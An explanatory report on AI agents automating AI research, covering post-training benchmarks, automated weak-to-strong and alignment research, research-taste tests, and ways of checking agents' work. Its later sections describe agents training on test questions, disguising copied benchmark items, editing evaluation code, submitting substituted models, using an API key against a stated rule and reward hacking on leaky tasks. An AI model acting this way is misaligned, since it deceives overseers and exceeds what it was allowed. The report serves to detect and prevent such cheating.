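Models trained by agents sometimes beat the official versions at function calling. In the benchmark, a model gets a request and a description of a function, and has to write a correct call with the exact values. If the request is to convert 50 euros to yen, the call needs the right amount and both currencies. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on this test, while Google's own version scores 67%.

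Google built its version for general use, including conversation, reasoning, code, many languages and function calling. The agent trained a separate copy of Gemma for each of the seven benchmarks, and it used one copy's entire budget on function calling. Comparing general skill would require testing that copy, which scored 89%, on all seven benchmarks. It would probably do badly on most of them, because it was trained only for function calling and narrow fine-tuning can weaken skills that a model already has.

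The same difference affects the totals. The official 51.1% comes from one general model per base model, while Opus 4.6's 23.2% comes from seven specialists per base model. Specializing is easier, yet the specialists' total is less than half as high.

The 89% is also one of the agent's best results. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged only 30.8% on function calling, partly because the judge disqualified some of its runs.

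Rank and colleagues give two more cases in which an agent won. One agent brought SmolLM3 to 91% on function calling, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version. This result is more impressive because Hugging Face had trained that model to use tools. The other case is Gemma on GPQA, with 33% compared with 31%. Rank and colleagues call this a substantial gain, but GPQA has 448 questions, so the difference is fewer than ten answers. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, especially in the best of many runs.

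### Later scores

Claude Opus 4.7 took first place from Opus 4.6 on 24 April 2026, according to the website's changelog, and the maintainers added GPT-5.5 five days later. The *PostTrainBench* page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, takes its scores from the same leaderboard, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

Some early scores also changed. In March the maintainers reran several agents that had edited the chat template, the pattern of markers that shows a model where each message begins and ends.

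Rank and colleagues plan harder versions of the benchmark, with new target benchmarks and newer base models. These changes would shift the scores of both the base models and the official versions of those models. A total of 40% on a later version of the benchmark could be a worse result than 30% on the first, so each total has to be judged against the baselines for its own version.

### AutoTrainess: giving the agent a procedure

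An experienced engineer would have tried a short run before starting one that takes 15 hours. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, wrote habits like this into a set of instructions and scripts. The agent has to work in rounds, each with five steps:

1. Plan: review the earlier results, choose one main objective, and state what result would count as success.
2. Prepare data: check how the benchmark presents its questions and reads the answers, then choose sources, build a dataset and inspect it. If the inspection finds a fault, the agent has to rebuild the data or go back and choose other sources.
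3. Train: use one particular software package through ready-made scripts, and begin with a small trial run.
4. Evaluate: run the benchmark's real evaluation program, read 15 random answers, and decide whether the main faults come from the data, the training or the format.
5. Log: record the data, settings, score, likely cause and next step.

The instructions also forbid the agent to stop on its own, which addresses the early quitting that Rank and colleagues saw. Some rules are still loose, such as the one that allows the agent to compare two versions on as few as 32 questions for a small benchmark. A model that answers 30% of all questions correctly will often score anywhere from 14% to 46% on a sample of that size, so the agent may well keep the worse version.

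Yu and colleagues ran the 28 tasks with and without these workflows:

| Agent | Without workflows | With workflows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI | 23.21 | 26.94 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.71 | 23.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.13 | 19.58 |

In the first row, the share of the gap closed rises from 36% to about 45%. Yu and colleagues give one score per set-up, and luck could explain a difference of this size. Rank and colleagues had measured 20.2% for the same model and scaffold, 3 points lower than Yu and colleagues did, even though Yu and colleagues used a slower GPU, the H20. The function-calling scores, 31% in one test and 74% in the other, could alone account for that difference. The consistency of the improvement is better evidence, since the workflows raised the score in 10 of the 12 combinations of three agents and four base models.

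For GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, about 90% of the gain came from function calling, which rose from 74% to 97%, and GPQA, which rose from 22% to 29%. HumanEval stayed at about 38%. On AIME, the four models' combined total fell from four correct answers out of 120 to two. The workflows seem to have made runs more reliable and the answer format more consistent, without adding much skill in mathematics or coding.

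This may also explain why DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker agent, gained more. Three of its four GPQA models scored exactly the same as the untrained base models without the workflows, compared with only one when it used them. Identical scores are what we would expect if the runs had produced nothing usable.

Yu and colleagues also removed one part of the workflows at a time and repeated the tasks for Qwen3-4B:

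| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| All workflows | 32.6 |
| Without data preparation | 29.1 |
| Without logging and planning | 24.1 |
| Without evaluation | 24.0 |
| Without training | 20.2 |
| No workflows | 26.7 |

Three of the incomplete versions did worse than an agent with no workflows at all. Some of this may be noise, since each score comes from only seven tasks, but the steps also depend on each other. When Yu and colleagues removed the training workflow, training commands failed no more often than before, but the failure rate for evaluation commands rose from 7.6% to 12.0%. They think this happened because the agent no longer saved its models in a consistent place and form. Without logging and planning, 19.6% of evaluation commands failed, because the agent lost track of which model to test and which fixes had already worked.

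With all the workflows, the agent sent 111 trained versions to evaluation and kept seven as improvements, a success rate of about 6%. Without the workflows, it sent 86 and kept five. In Karpathy's autoresearch, about 3% of the experiments led to an improvement, so a low success rate seems normal for this kind of search.

The most successful changes brought the training closer to the format of the test. Choosing data that resembled the benchmark coincided with an improvement in 8 of 26 cases, and changing the chat template in 7 of 31. Preference tuning did so in only 1 of 35. Agents tried it only after the first two hours, when they had already made the easy gains, so the low rate doesn't show that it is a poor method. Matching a format is less useful outside a benchmark, because a company's users don't all phrase their requests the same way.

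Agents also continued training from their best checkpoint more often than they restarted from the base model (322 times versus 133). Continuing saves time when the limit is ten hours, but any damage from an earlier round stays in the model. A team preparing a model for release has more reason to restart from the base model once it has chosen the training data.

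## Designing experiments and deciding what to try next

An agent in PostTrainBench picks its own methods, but people set its goal, and it can measure its score at any time. Researchers often have no such score. They have to decide which question is worth an experiment, what result would answer it, and whether to continue after a disappointing result.

Suppose a small model solves 30% of a set of maths problems after supervised fine-tuning, and the team has GPU time for one more three-day run. A researcher could tell an agent to double the number of worked answers, keep the other settings and report the new score. Anyone could then check the agent's work by inspecting the data and settings and repeating the evaluation.

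Now suppose the agent has to choose the experiment. It picks the extra worked answers, and the score rises to 34%. That was a bad choice if RL would have reached 40%, but the team can only find out by running RL too. With ten candidate experiments, scoring a single choice takes thirty days of computing instead of three, and the comparison still leaves out experiments nobody thought of. A run that doesn't raise the score may also be the most useful one if it rules out an expensive plan.

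*AI Research Preference Models* (2026) explains that an agent can write a candidate change quickly, but running it may take from hours to decades of GPU time. Agents can therefore propose far more changes than anyone has the compute to test, which makes it important to choose the right ones to run.

### The weak-to-strong project

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes agents that designed their own experiments on the open problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

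In the main test, a model has to judge which of two chat replies is better. A weak model with 0.5 billion parameters labels the training examples, with many mistakes, and a student with 4 billion parameters learns from them. The floor is the weak model's own performance. The ceiling is the student's performance when it trains on correct labels. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers, calculated in the same way as in PostTrainBench:

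recovered gap = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result recovered about 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

Some of the agents' methods were simple. One recovered 68% by training the student first on the half of the examples where the weak model was most confident, then on all of them at half the learning rate. Another recovered 75% by training on the half of the examples whose labels best matched those of similar examples, with similarity measured using the strong model's internal representation. The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

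People chose the problem, built the datasets, wrote the scoring and gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents converged on a few ideas and made slower progress. But more detailed guidance made them do worse in development runs, where they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. AutoTrainess found the opposite, perhaps because its agents had only ten hours and lost much of that time to avoidable mistakes.

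The 23% is a weak measure of what people can do. The two researchers were tuning existing methods, and at eight hours a day they would have put in about 112 hours between them. The agents started with working code for those methods and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they used test-set scores to guide their search. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best by luck and used it to train the next generation.

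The results only partly transferred to new data and models. The best method also worked on maths and coding data, but another worked on maths and failed on code. Wen and colleagues then used Anthropic's production training system to try one method on Claude Sonnet 4. The method had earlier recovered 78% of the gap, but here it raised the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that they measured the larger model's preferences too crudely, so the method might still work at that scale. But this failed attempt is the only evidence about production models, and the agents' ideas tended to depend on quirks of the data and models used in their search.

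### Ten alignment failures

An alignment failure is behaviour that goes against what a model's developers or users want. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten of them:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by a trick |
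| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it privately knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that go beyond the source provided |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
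| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a literature survey and the results so far, described its next method in a short paper, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. Agents were not allowed to use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

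The score was again the share of a gap that a method closed, this time the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The program took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks. Gains of 80% and 20% on two benchmarks give 40%, while gains of 80% and 0% give zero, so a method had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero. The program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or instruction-following.

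According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

As in the NanoGPT speedrun, the agents mostly found good versions of known ideas, and most of their methods came from the research literature. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents got cleaner examples by steering the model (adjusting its internal activity while it writes). For power seeking, 95% used preference tuning. For jailbreaks, the agents combined safety fine-tuning with an edit to the part of the network's activity that governs refusals. About three quarters of all the methods built their data from the small model's own output, and methods with larger datasets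 didn't score better.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, each with at least a year's experience and a paper on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

But the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human figure is used. On deception, Anthropic compares 85% for the agents, an average of final results from several runs, with 20% for six researchers, an average of all their ideas, good and bad. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human idea at only 20%.

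The comparison does show that 150 quick attempts can beat one careful guess. Wen and colleagues similarly ask whether research needs good taste or just a wide variety of attempts. The answer depends on how long each attempt takes. At 30 minutes each, 150 attempts take 75 GPU-hours. At three days each, as in the maths example, they would take 450 days if run one after another, so the team would have to choose carefully.

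In 30 further runs, the agents started from one of the human ideas, and they did about as well as in 30 runs without one. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, although different starting directions had clearly helped in the weak-to-strong project. This may be because the literature survey gave every run human ideas from the start.

In an early test on a more realistic model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 but had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on Petri, a tool that plays out long conversations to provoke bad behaviour. The released Opus 4.8 scores 72%. Anthropic calls Sonnet 5's approach roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production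 procedure. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the score on the ten failures Petri measured here, while production training has to cover far more.

### Letting people iterate too

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares people and models more fairly. The person or model being tested only describes experiments and reads the reports. The same agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, always writes the code, so programming skill gives no advantage. The eight tasks cover areas such as fine-tuning and selecting pretraining data. Each attempt gets 40 hours of GPU time, and both people and models can learn from each result. At least two of 24 experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

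The main measure is the expert's GPU time divided by the GPU time a model needs to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 1.68 on the seven tasks it didn't refuse, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may be no better than the experts.

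This is good evidence that at least one current model can design experiments as well as a specialist. But Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problem and the score, and deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback.

### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research tasks that had no score. The tasks were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees and a GPU budget to investigate one question and write a paper. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then reviewed the agent's paper.

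One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits through changes to its parameters. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model's predictions from tables have become less accurate on new data.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. The original authors still rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They gave these reasons:

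- In the alarm paper, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that none could. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap". The alarm it proposed instead closely resembled published methods, and most of its tests used artificial changes to the data.
- In the personality paper, the agent hand-picked five traits and used small datasets that it had largely made up. It measured each trait mainly by counting typical words, after training the model on text typical of that trait, so a high score proved little. David Africa, the reviewer, also couldn't see what practical problem the method solved.
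- Both papers were so dense that the reviewers struggled to tell what mattered.

Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents went wrong when deciding what to do next. The personality agent had planned to explore three methods for 36 to 48 hours, but settled on the first after five hours. The alarm agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left.

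The agents often based these decisions on tests that were too small. If a new method raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, and an agent tests the old and new methods on 30 separate questions each, the new one will appear no better about a quarter of the time. An agent that drops ideas after one such test will discard many good ones. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats and weakened their claims instead of designing a stronger experiment. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

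Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers in mind, and there was no comparison with a person given the same six days. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. Stronger models have come out since. The scaffold probably didn't cause the papers' faults, because a rerun of the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex had similar ones. More GPUs wouldn't have helped much either, since the reviewers mainly objected to the choice of experiments and the conclusions.

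Reviewers less familiar with the question might have missed some of these faults. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could convince people that a badly misaligned model is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to mislead anyone.

### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic also tested how well models make the smaller decisions in a research project. It used real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed a model only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. To check the judge,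 Anthropic repeated the test at moments when the researcher had chosen a strong next step.

| Moments | Number | How often the judge preferred the model's step |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had gone astray | 129 | 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview |
| The researcher's move was strong | 127 | about 20% for the models tested |

With 129 moments, the 95% margin of error on the 64% is about eight points, so the result is better than chance. The rise from 51% suggests that newer models make better suggestions in these situations. These results don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when they had chosen badly. The judge also knew that the researcher's step had led nowhere, while nobody had tried the model's step.

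The 20% shows that the judge doesn't simply favour Claude's suggestions, and that replacing good human decisions with a model's would usually lead to worse ones. Researchers aren't necessarily four times as good as models, though, because the 20% comes from the opposite selection.

The two figures together give a rough idea of when it would pay to follow the model every time. Suppose all decisions were of these two types, the 20% held for Mythos Preview, and a share q of the researcher's decisions were mistakes. The model would then win

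0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of the comparisons. This is more than half only if q is above about 68%, and few researchers go wrong that often. A model's suggestion can still be useful as a second opinion, but at the time the researcher doesn't know which decisions are the mistakes.

### Choosing before the results are in

The maths example showed that scoring a choice also requires running the alternatives. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) could do this because its experiments were small, taking at most 45 minutes on one GPU. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, they proposed five experiments, predicted the outcomes and ranked the proposals, once as a single agent and once as a team. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three judge models assessed the results.

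The judges rated 194 of the experiments as sound, valuable and new. Of these, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. The models were weaker at choosing among their own proposals. Their top choice matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment the model had written first. All the judges were language models, so human experts might rate the experiments differently.

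Models have some ability to predict results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a system on GPT-4.1 to predict which of two research ideas would score better on a set of benchmarks. It was right 64.4% of the time for ideas about language processing, compared with 50% for guessing and well ahead of human experts. For unpublished ideas, it was right 63.6% of the time. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) distinguishes such forecasts from choosing the next direction of a project, which may have no single measure of progress. In the maths example, a good forecaster could predict that RL would score higher, but the team would still have to decide whether the model needs to be better at maths.

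Records of past experiments can improve these predictions. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), from Amazon and several universities, used more than 2,600 experiment records representing over 171,000 GPU-hours. When models were given knowledge drawn from earlier experiments of the same kind, the correlation between their predicted ranking of untested changes and the actual ranking rose by 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match. When agents could run only a fixed number of experiments, the best improvement they found was 15.8% larger with this knowledge. Adding it sometimes helped more than switching to another model or allowing more reasoning. Teams therefore have a good reason to keep detailed records of failed experiments, which researchers rarely publish.

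## Checking the work: contamination, cheating and hidden bugs

A record of past experiments helps only if its scores are right. An agent can get a good score by training on the test questions or breaking some other rule, and an ordinary bug can raise or lower a score. In all these cases the training program may finish without an error, so someone has to look for the fault.

### Test questions in the training data

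Most of the agents in PostTrainBench acknowledged early in their runs that they were not allowed to train on the test questions. A judge model that audited a later group of agents still raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of them, in 84 runs. The benchmark's developers suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since Opus 4.6 also had the highest score. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second and also ran three times per task, received no flags.

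The most common form of contamination was training directly on the test set. MiniMax M2.5 trained its model on all 448 GPQA questions, repeated ten times, and wrote in a script comment that the purpose was to overfit. This can also happen by mistake. Hugging Face's site hosts the function-calling test under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often didn't recognize these as the test questions. Searching the training data for exact copies of the test questions catches both cases.

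Some agents copied test questions into files that they labelled as synthetic data. Opus 4.6 once added "_custom" to the names of copied HumanEval functions and left the logic, descriptions and tests unchanged. A filter that compares only function names, such as the one Opus 4.5 wrote when it trained Gemma, would miss these copies, but a search for long sequences of matching words would still find the descriptions. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* reports the results of such searches for many benchmarks across public text collections. Exact search misses reworded questions, so a team should also compare texts by meaning and have a person read the closest pairs.

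A third route is to tailor the training data to the test without including any test questions. Opus 4.6 went through the function-calling mistakes of the model it was training by question number, and wrote training examples for those types of mistake. Kimi K2.5 read HealthBench's evaluation files to find the themes and grading criteria, then wrote data to match. Engineers also study their models' mistakes, which is good practice as long as the final score comes from other questions. A team can therefore give the agent one set of questions to work with and keep a second set hidden. If the model does much better on the first set, the agent has probably fitted the training to those questions.

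The last route is to use a public dataset that someone else derived from the test, which even a careful engineer could miss. Opus 4.6 trained on CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction, which contains problems derived from HumanEval. If the wording has changed too much for a text search, the team has to trace where the dataset's problems came from.

The timing of a contamination check also matters. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four small models on 25 billion tokens, with and without five copies of the test questions from GSM8K (maths) and MBPP (coding) near the start. The contaminated models' scores jumped after training on the questions, then fell back to about the level of the clean models. SFT or RL on clean data brought the advantage back. It was above 2 points in nearly every comparison and reached 4 points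 for the smallest model. The differences are small, and the error bars leave out chance variation between training runs, but the pattern was mostly consistent across two model families.

A team that checks for inflated scores only after pretraining could therefore miss the problem. Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the models on GSMPlus, a set of edited GSM8K questions. After SFT, the contaminated models' extra advantage appeared on GSM8K but not on GSMPlus, so they had memorised questions instead of getting better at maths. If a new model gains 10 points over its predecessor on GSM8K but only 1 on GSMPlus, contamination is a likely explanation. Similar gains on both are weaker evidence against contamination after RL, because RL also gave the contaminated models an advantage on GSMPlus, though a smaller one than on GSM8K.

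### Substituted models and forbidden tools

In early versions of PostTrainBench, one agent edited the evaluation program to raise its scores, and another downloaded a finished chat model instead of training the base model. The developers rewrote the instructions and added the judge model, but Kimi K2.5 later still broke the rule against substituting another model. After several failed attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B, it submitted the official chat version and explained why in a note in its script.

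One sign of a substituted model is a sudden jump from unusable output to a good score, with no training run in between. The team can compare the submitted file's checksum (a short code computed from the file's contents) with the checksums of public releases. A few extra training steps would change the checksum, though, so the stronger test is to rerun the agent's script from the base model and see whether it produces a similar model.

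Some PostTrainBench tasks use an OpenAI model for grading, so the agent gets a key to OpenAI's API, the paid service through which programs use the company's models. A note in the evaluation script forbids any other use of the key. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with the API. It then spent hours on training runs that produced garbled text. Around the seventh hour, it used the key to generate training examples without mentioning the rule again. The developers think the rule had probably dropped out of its context, the text a model can take into account at one time.

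Repeating the rule to the agent might have helped, but restricting the API key is safer. If the key works only for requests from the evaluation program, the restriction holds even if the agent forgets the rule. Where that is impractical, the provider's usage log still records how many requests the agent made and when.

PostTrainBench's judge runs on GPT-5.1 Codex. Its instructions describe the code's author as a student and list unclear overlaps with the test as disallowed. In the larger audit, it examined all the code, including training scripts and data pipelines. That audit and the reruns of agents that had edited the chat template make the later scores more trustworthy, but the judge can still miss cheating or flag legitimate work. Several of the agents it caught had explained what they were doing in code comments, and cheating would be harder to recognise in the same code without them.

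### Leaks between training and test data

Suppose a dataset contains ten scans from each of a thousand patients, and an agent splits the scans at random. Most patients then have scans in both the training data and the test data. A model can score well by recognising the patient, but it will do worse on new patients.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built three tasks with planted faults of this kind. The agent has to predict a number or a label from a table of data. It can measure its score on a public test set, but never sees a second, hidden set that lacks the fault. In the first task, each row belongs to a source, like a patient, and the number to predict is

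target = learnable signal + offset of the source + noise

The offset is unrelated to the other columns, so a model can't predict it from them. But the same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up the offset in the training data. In the second task, rows in the public test have near-copies in the training data with the same target.

The labels in the third task are coin flips, so there is nothing to learn. An agent can still get a high public score by trying many predictions and keeping the best. The smallest version has only 20 test rows, and a random set of guesses gets at least 15 right, or 75%, about 2% of the time. An agent that tries 100 unrelated sets therefore has an 88% chance of finding one that scores at least 75%, although the true accuracy is 50%.

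Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On average, two judge models classed 57.1% of the final submissions as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% when sources overlapped, 72.5% with near-copies, and 16.3% on the coin flips.

On the task scored by accuracy, submissions classed as reward hacking typically scored 25 percentage points lower on the hidden set than on the public one, compared with half a point for the others. Most of the others also scored slightly lower on the hidden set, so a small drop is normal. The judges saw the hidden scores before deciding, so the scores don't independently confirm their verdicts.

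In half of the runs, the instructions asked only for a high public score and didn't mention validity, so it is debatable whether an agent that looked up the offsets was cheating. In the other half, the instructions warned against leaks, duplicates and overlapping sources. The rate was only slightly lower with the warning (54.0%, compared with 60.2%), and more than half of that difference came from GPT-5.4, so a warning in the prompt is a poor substitute for a hidden test.

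Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, tested current models on a broader benchmark called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives a cheating rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for xAI's Grok. Choosing a different model could reduce cheating, but if an agent cheated in 11% of runs on a real project, a team that launched 30 runs would still have a 97% chance of at least one dishonest result.

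### Bugs that raise no error

A silent bug lets a program finish but makes its result wrong. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) argues that no universal test can catch all such bugs and that each type needs its own, because the correct result depends on the operation and its inputs.

In SFT, for example, a loss mask marks which tokens count towards the loss, normally only those in the answer. If the mask is missing and a question has 300 tokens and its answer 100, three quarters of the training signal comes from predicting the question. The loss still falls, because questions are predictable too. To test the mask, an engineer can change one question token in the list of correct outputs, leave the input alone, and compute the loss again. The loss should stay exactly the same, but changing an answer token should alter it. The engineer should also check that the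 marker at the end of the answer counts, or the model may never learn to stop.

The attention mask marks which positions contain only padding. In *torchtest2*, Gwardys (2026) found published Hugging Face models that ignore the mask. Replacing the padding with random tokens exposes this fault, because the output for the real text changes when it should not.

A mismatched chat template can make a good model score badly. Gemini 3 Pro trained SmolLM3 with one template, then discovered the evaluation program used a different one for that model. Gemini changed SmolLM3's configuration so that the program treated it as a Qwen model and chose another template, and reported this in its final message. A one-minute test before training would have prevented the problem by passing the same conversation through the training code and the evaluation code and comparing the resulting tokens one by one.

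Splitting a model across GPUs creates more places for silent bugs. *TTrace* (2025) describes a checking tool that detected 11 known silent bugs in Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two libraries for training large models. It also found three new bugs in the latest stable releases, and Nvidia confirmed them. Some of the bugs caused a calculation to use numbers that were out of date, wrongly scaled or in the wrong order. To look for such faults, an engineer can train a tiny model for a few steps on one GPU, repeat the steps with the model split across several, and compare the losses and parameter updates, which should match apart from rounding.

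Gwardys's library, torchtest2, packages 18 checks that run on a single batch of data, typically in about a second. These are three of them:

- The loss of an untrained model should be close to ln C, where C is the number of possible answers, because the model can only guess. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is about 11.5. The rule doesn't apply to fine-tuning, where the first loss should instead match the base model's loss on the same text.
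- A model that trains repeatedly on one small batch should almost memorise it. If the loss barely falls, something is probably disconnected.
- Replacing one example in a batch should not change the outputs for the others. This check found a bug in GCViT, a published image model, whose predictions for one image depended on the other images in the batch.

The library detected 78% of the bugs that Gwardys planted in 191 models not used in its development, while an older library's checks caught 40%. But only 3 of 28 real silent bugs that programmers had reported on Stack Overflow, and 3 of 18 in a second collection, were of a kind that such checks can find. The planted bugs were of the types the checks were designed for, whereas many real bugs appear only in a full training run. An agent's report that its code passed all the one-batch tests is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct.

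Comparing a new run with a known good one covers more of these cases. Gwardys describes another tool, TrainCheck, which derives rules from trusted training runs and checks new runs against them. It caught 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step. But a team building something new may not have a trusted run.

### Faults in the test itself

The score can also be wrong even when the training worked. In a lecture on evaluation, Lambert points to bugs in answer extraction, the step that picks the final answer out of the model's text. If the reference answer is "1000", a poorly written program may reject "1,000". An engineer can look for such bugs by running the scoring program on correct answers in several formats, then reading a sample of the model's actual answers that the program rejected.

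The software that runs the model during the test may also be at fault. *Ekka* (2026) collected 90 silent errors from vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models. A team can check for such errors by running a few prompts through a slower, simpler implementation and comparing the next-token probabilities.

Benchmarks also contain faulty questions, even after careful review. Three experts independently checked each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* nevertheless describes remaining faults, based on an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't consistently solve. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. If all of those tasks rejected correct solutions, an honest model could score no more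 than about 70%, and a higher score would be a reason to look for contamination.

### Automated code review

Many of these faults are visible in the code, so a reviewer could catch them before a run starts. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service.

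That result is useful because all of these bugs had got past the existing checks. But about two thirds of them would still have reached users, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raised. The test also covered only bugs that caused a noticeable incident on a website. A wrong loss mask makes a model somewhat worse without causing an outage, and people may never trace the problem to the mask.

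Anthropic presents the result as Claude finding mistakes that the company's engineers had missed. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so it mostly reviews code that Claude wrote, and it may not catch mistakes at the same rate. A model that misunderstands how a library handles padding can write a bug and then approve it because of the same misunderstanding.

Suppose 90 bugs reach review and the first reviewer catches 30. If a second reviewer also catches a third of all bugs, and its errors are independent of the first's, it finds 20 of the remaining 60, for a total of 50. If both reviewers miss the same bugs, the total stays at 30. When the same model does both reviews, the total is likely to be closer to 30 than to 50.

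Prasad and colleagues also tested whether judges go easier on agents from their own model family. They found no significant effect for either Claude or GPT, and a third judge from an unrelated family agreed with each of them on more than 93% of runs. This is somewhat reassuring about favouritism but less so about blind spots, because three models can agree and all be wrong, and because these judges could see the hidden scores. A reviewer that sees only code has much less information. Even with the hidden scores, one of the two main judges flagged 11.7% of submissions on the coin-flip task and the other flagged 21.0%.

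Developers can measure a reviewer's blind spots by planting known bugs in a copy of the code and counting how many it finds. They should include bugs from their own past projects, since Gwardys's results show how much easier artificial bugs can be to find. A reviewer from another model family should also help, as should giving the reviewer test results along with the code. A person can reasonably also read the few lines that decide what the model trains on and how the team scores it.

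### A checklist for accepting a training run

A team can combine these checks into a procedure for deciding whether to accept a model that an agent has trained. The order below starts with the checks that take the least time and compute, so that a bad run fails early. The hidden test comes near the end because the agent, or the people directing it, could use each set of results to fit the next version to the test. Wherever possible, the evidence should come from a machine or account that the agent can't change.

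| Step | What to check | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent did not alter the evaluation program, chat templates or test questions | Matching checksums from before and after the run |
| 2 | The submitted model came from the permitted base model | Checksum of the starting model, a complete training log, and a comparison with public releases |
| 3 | The agent used only permitted data and services | A list of every dataset with its origin, the scripts that generated new data, and the usage logs of all API keys |
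| 4 | The training data contains no test questions | Results of exact and meaning-based searches, with a person's notes on the closest matches |
| 5 | Training and test data share no sources or near-copies | A count of shared patients, users, documents or code projects, which should be zero |
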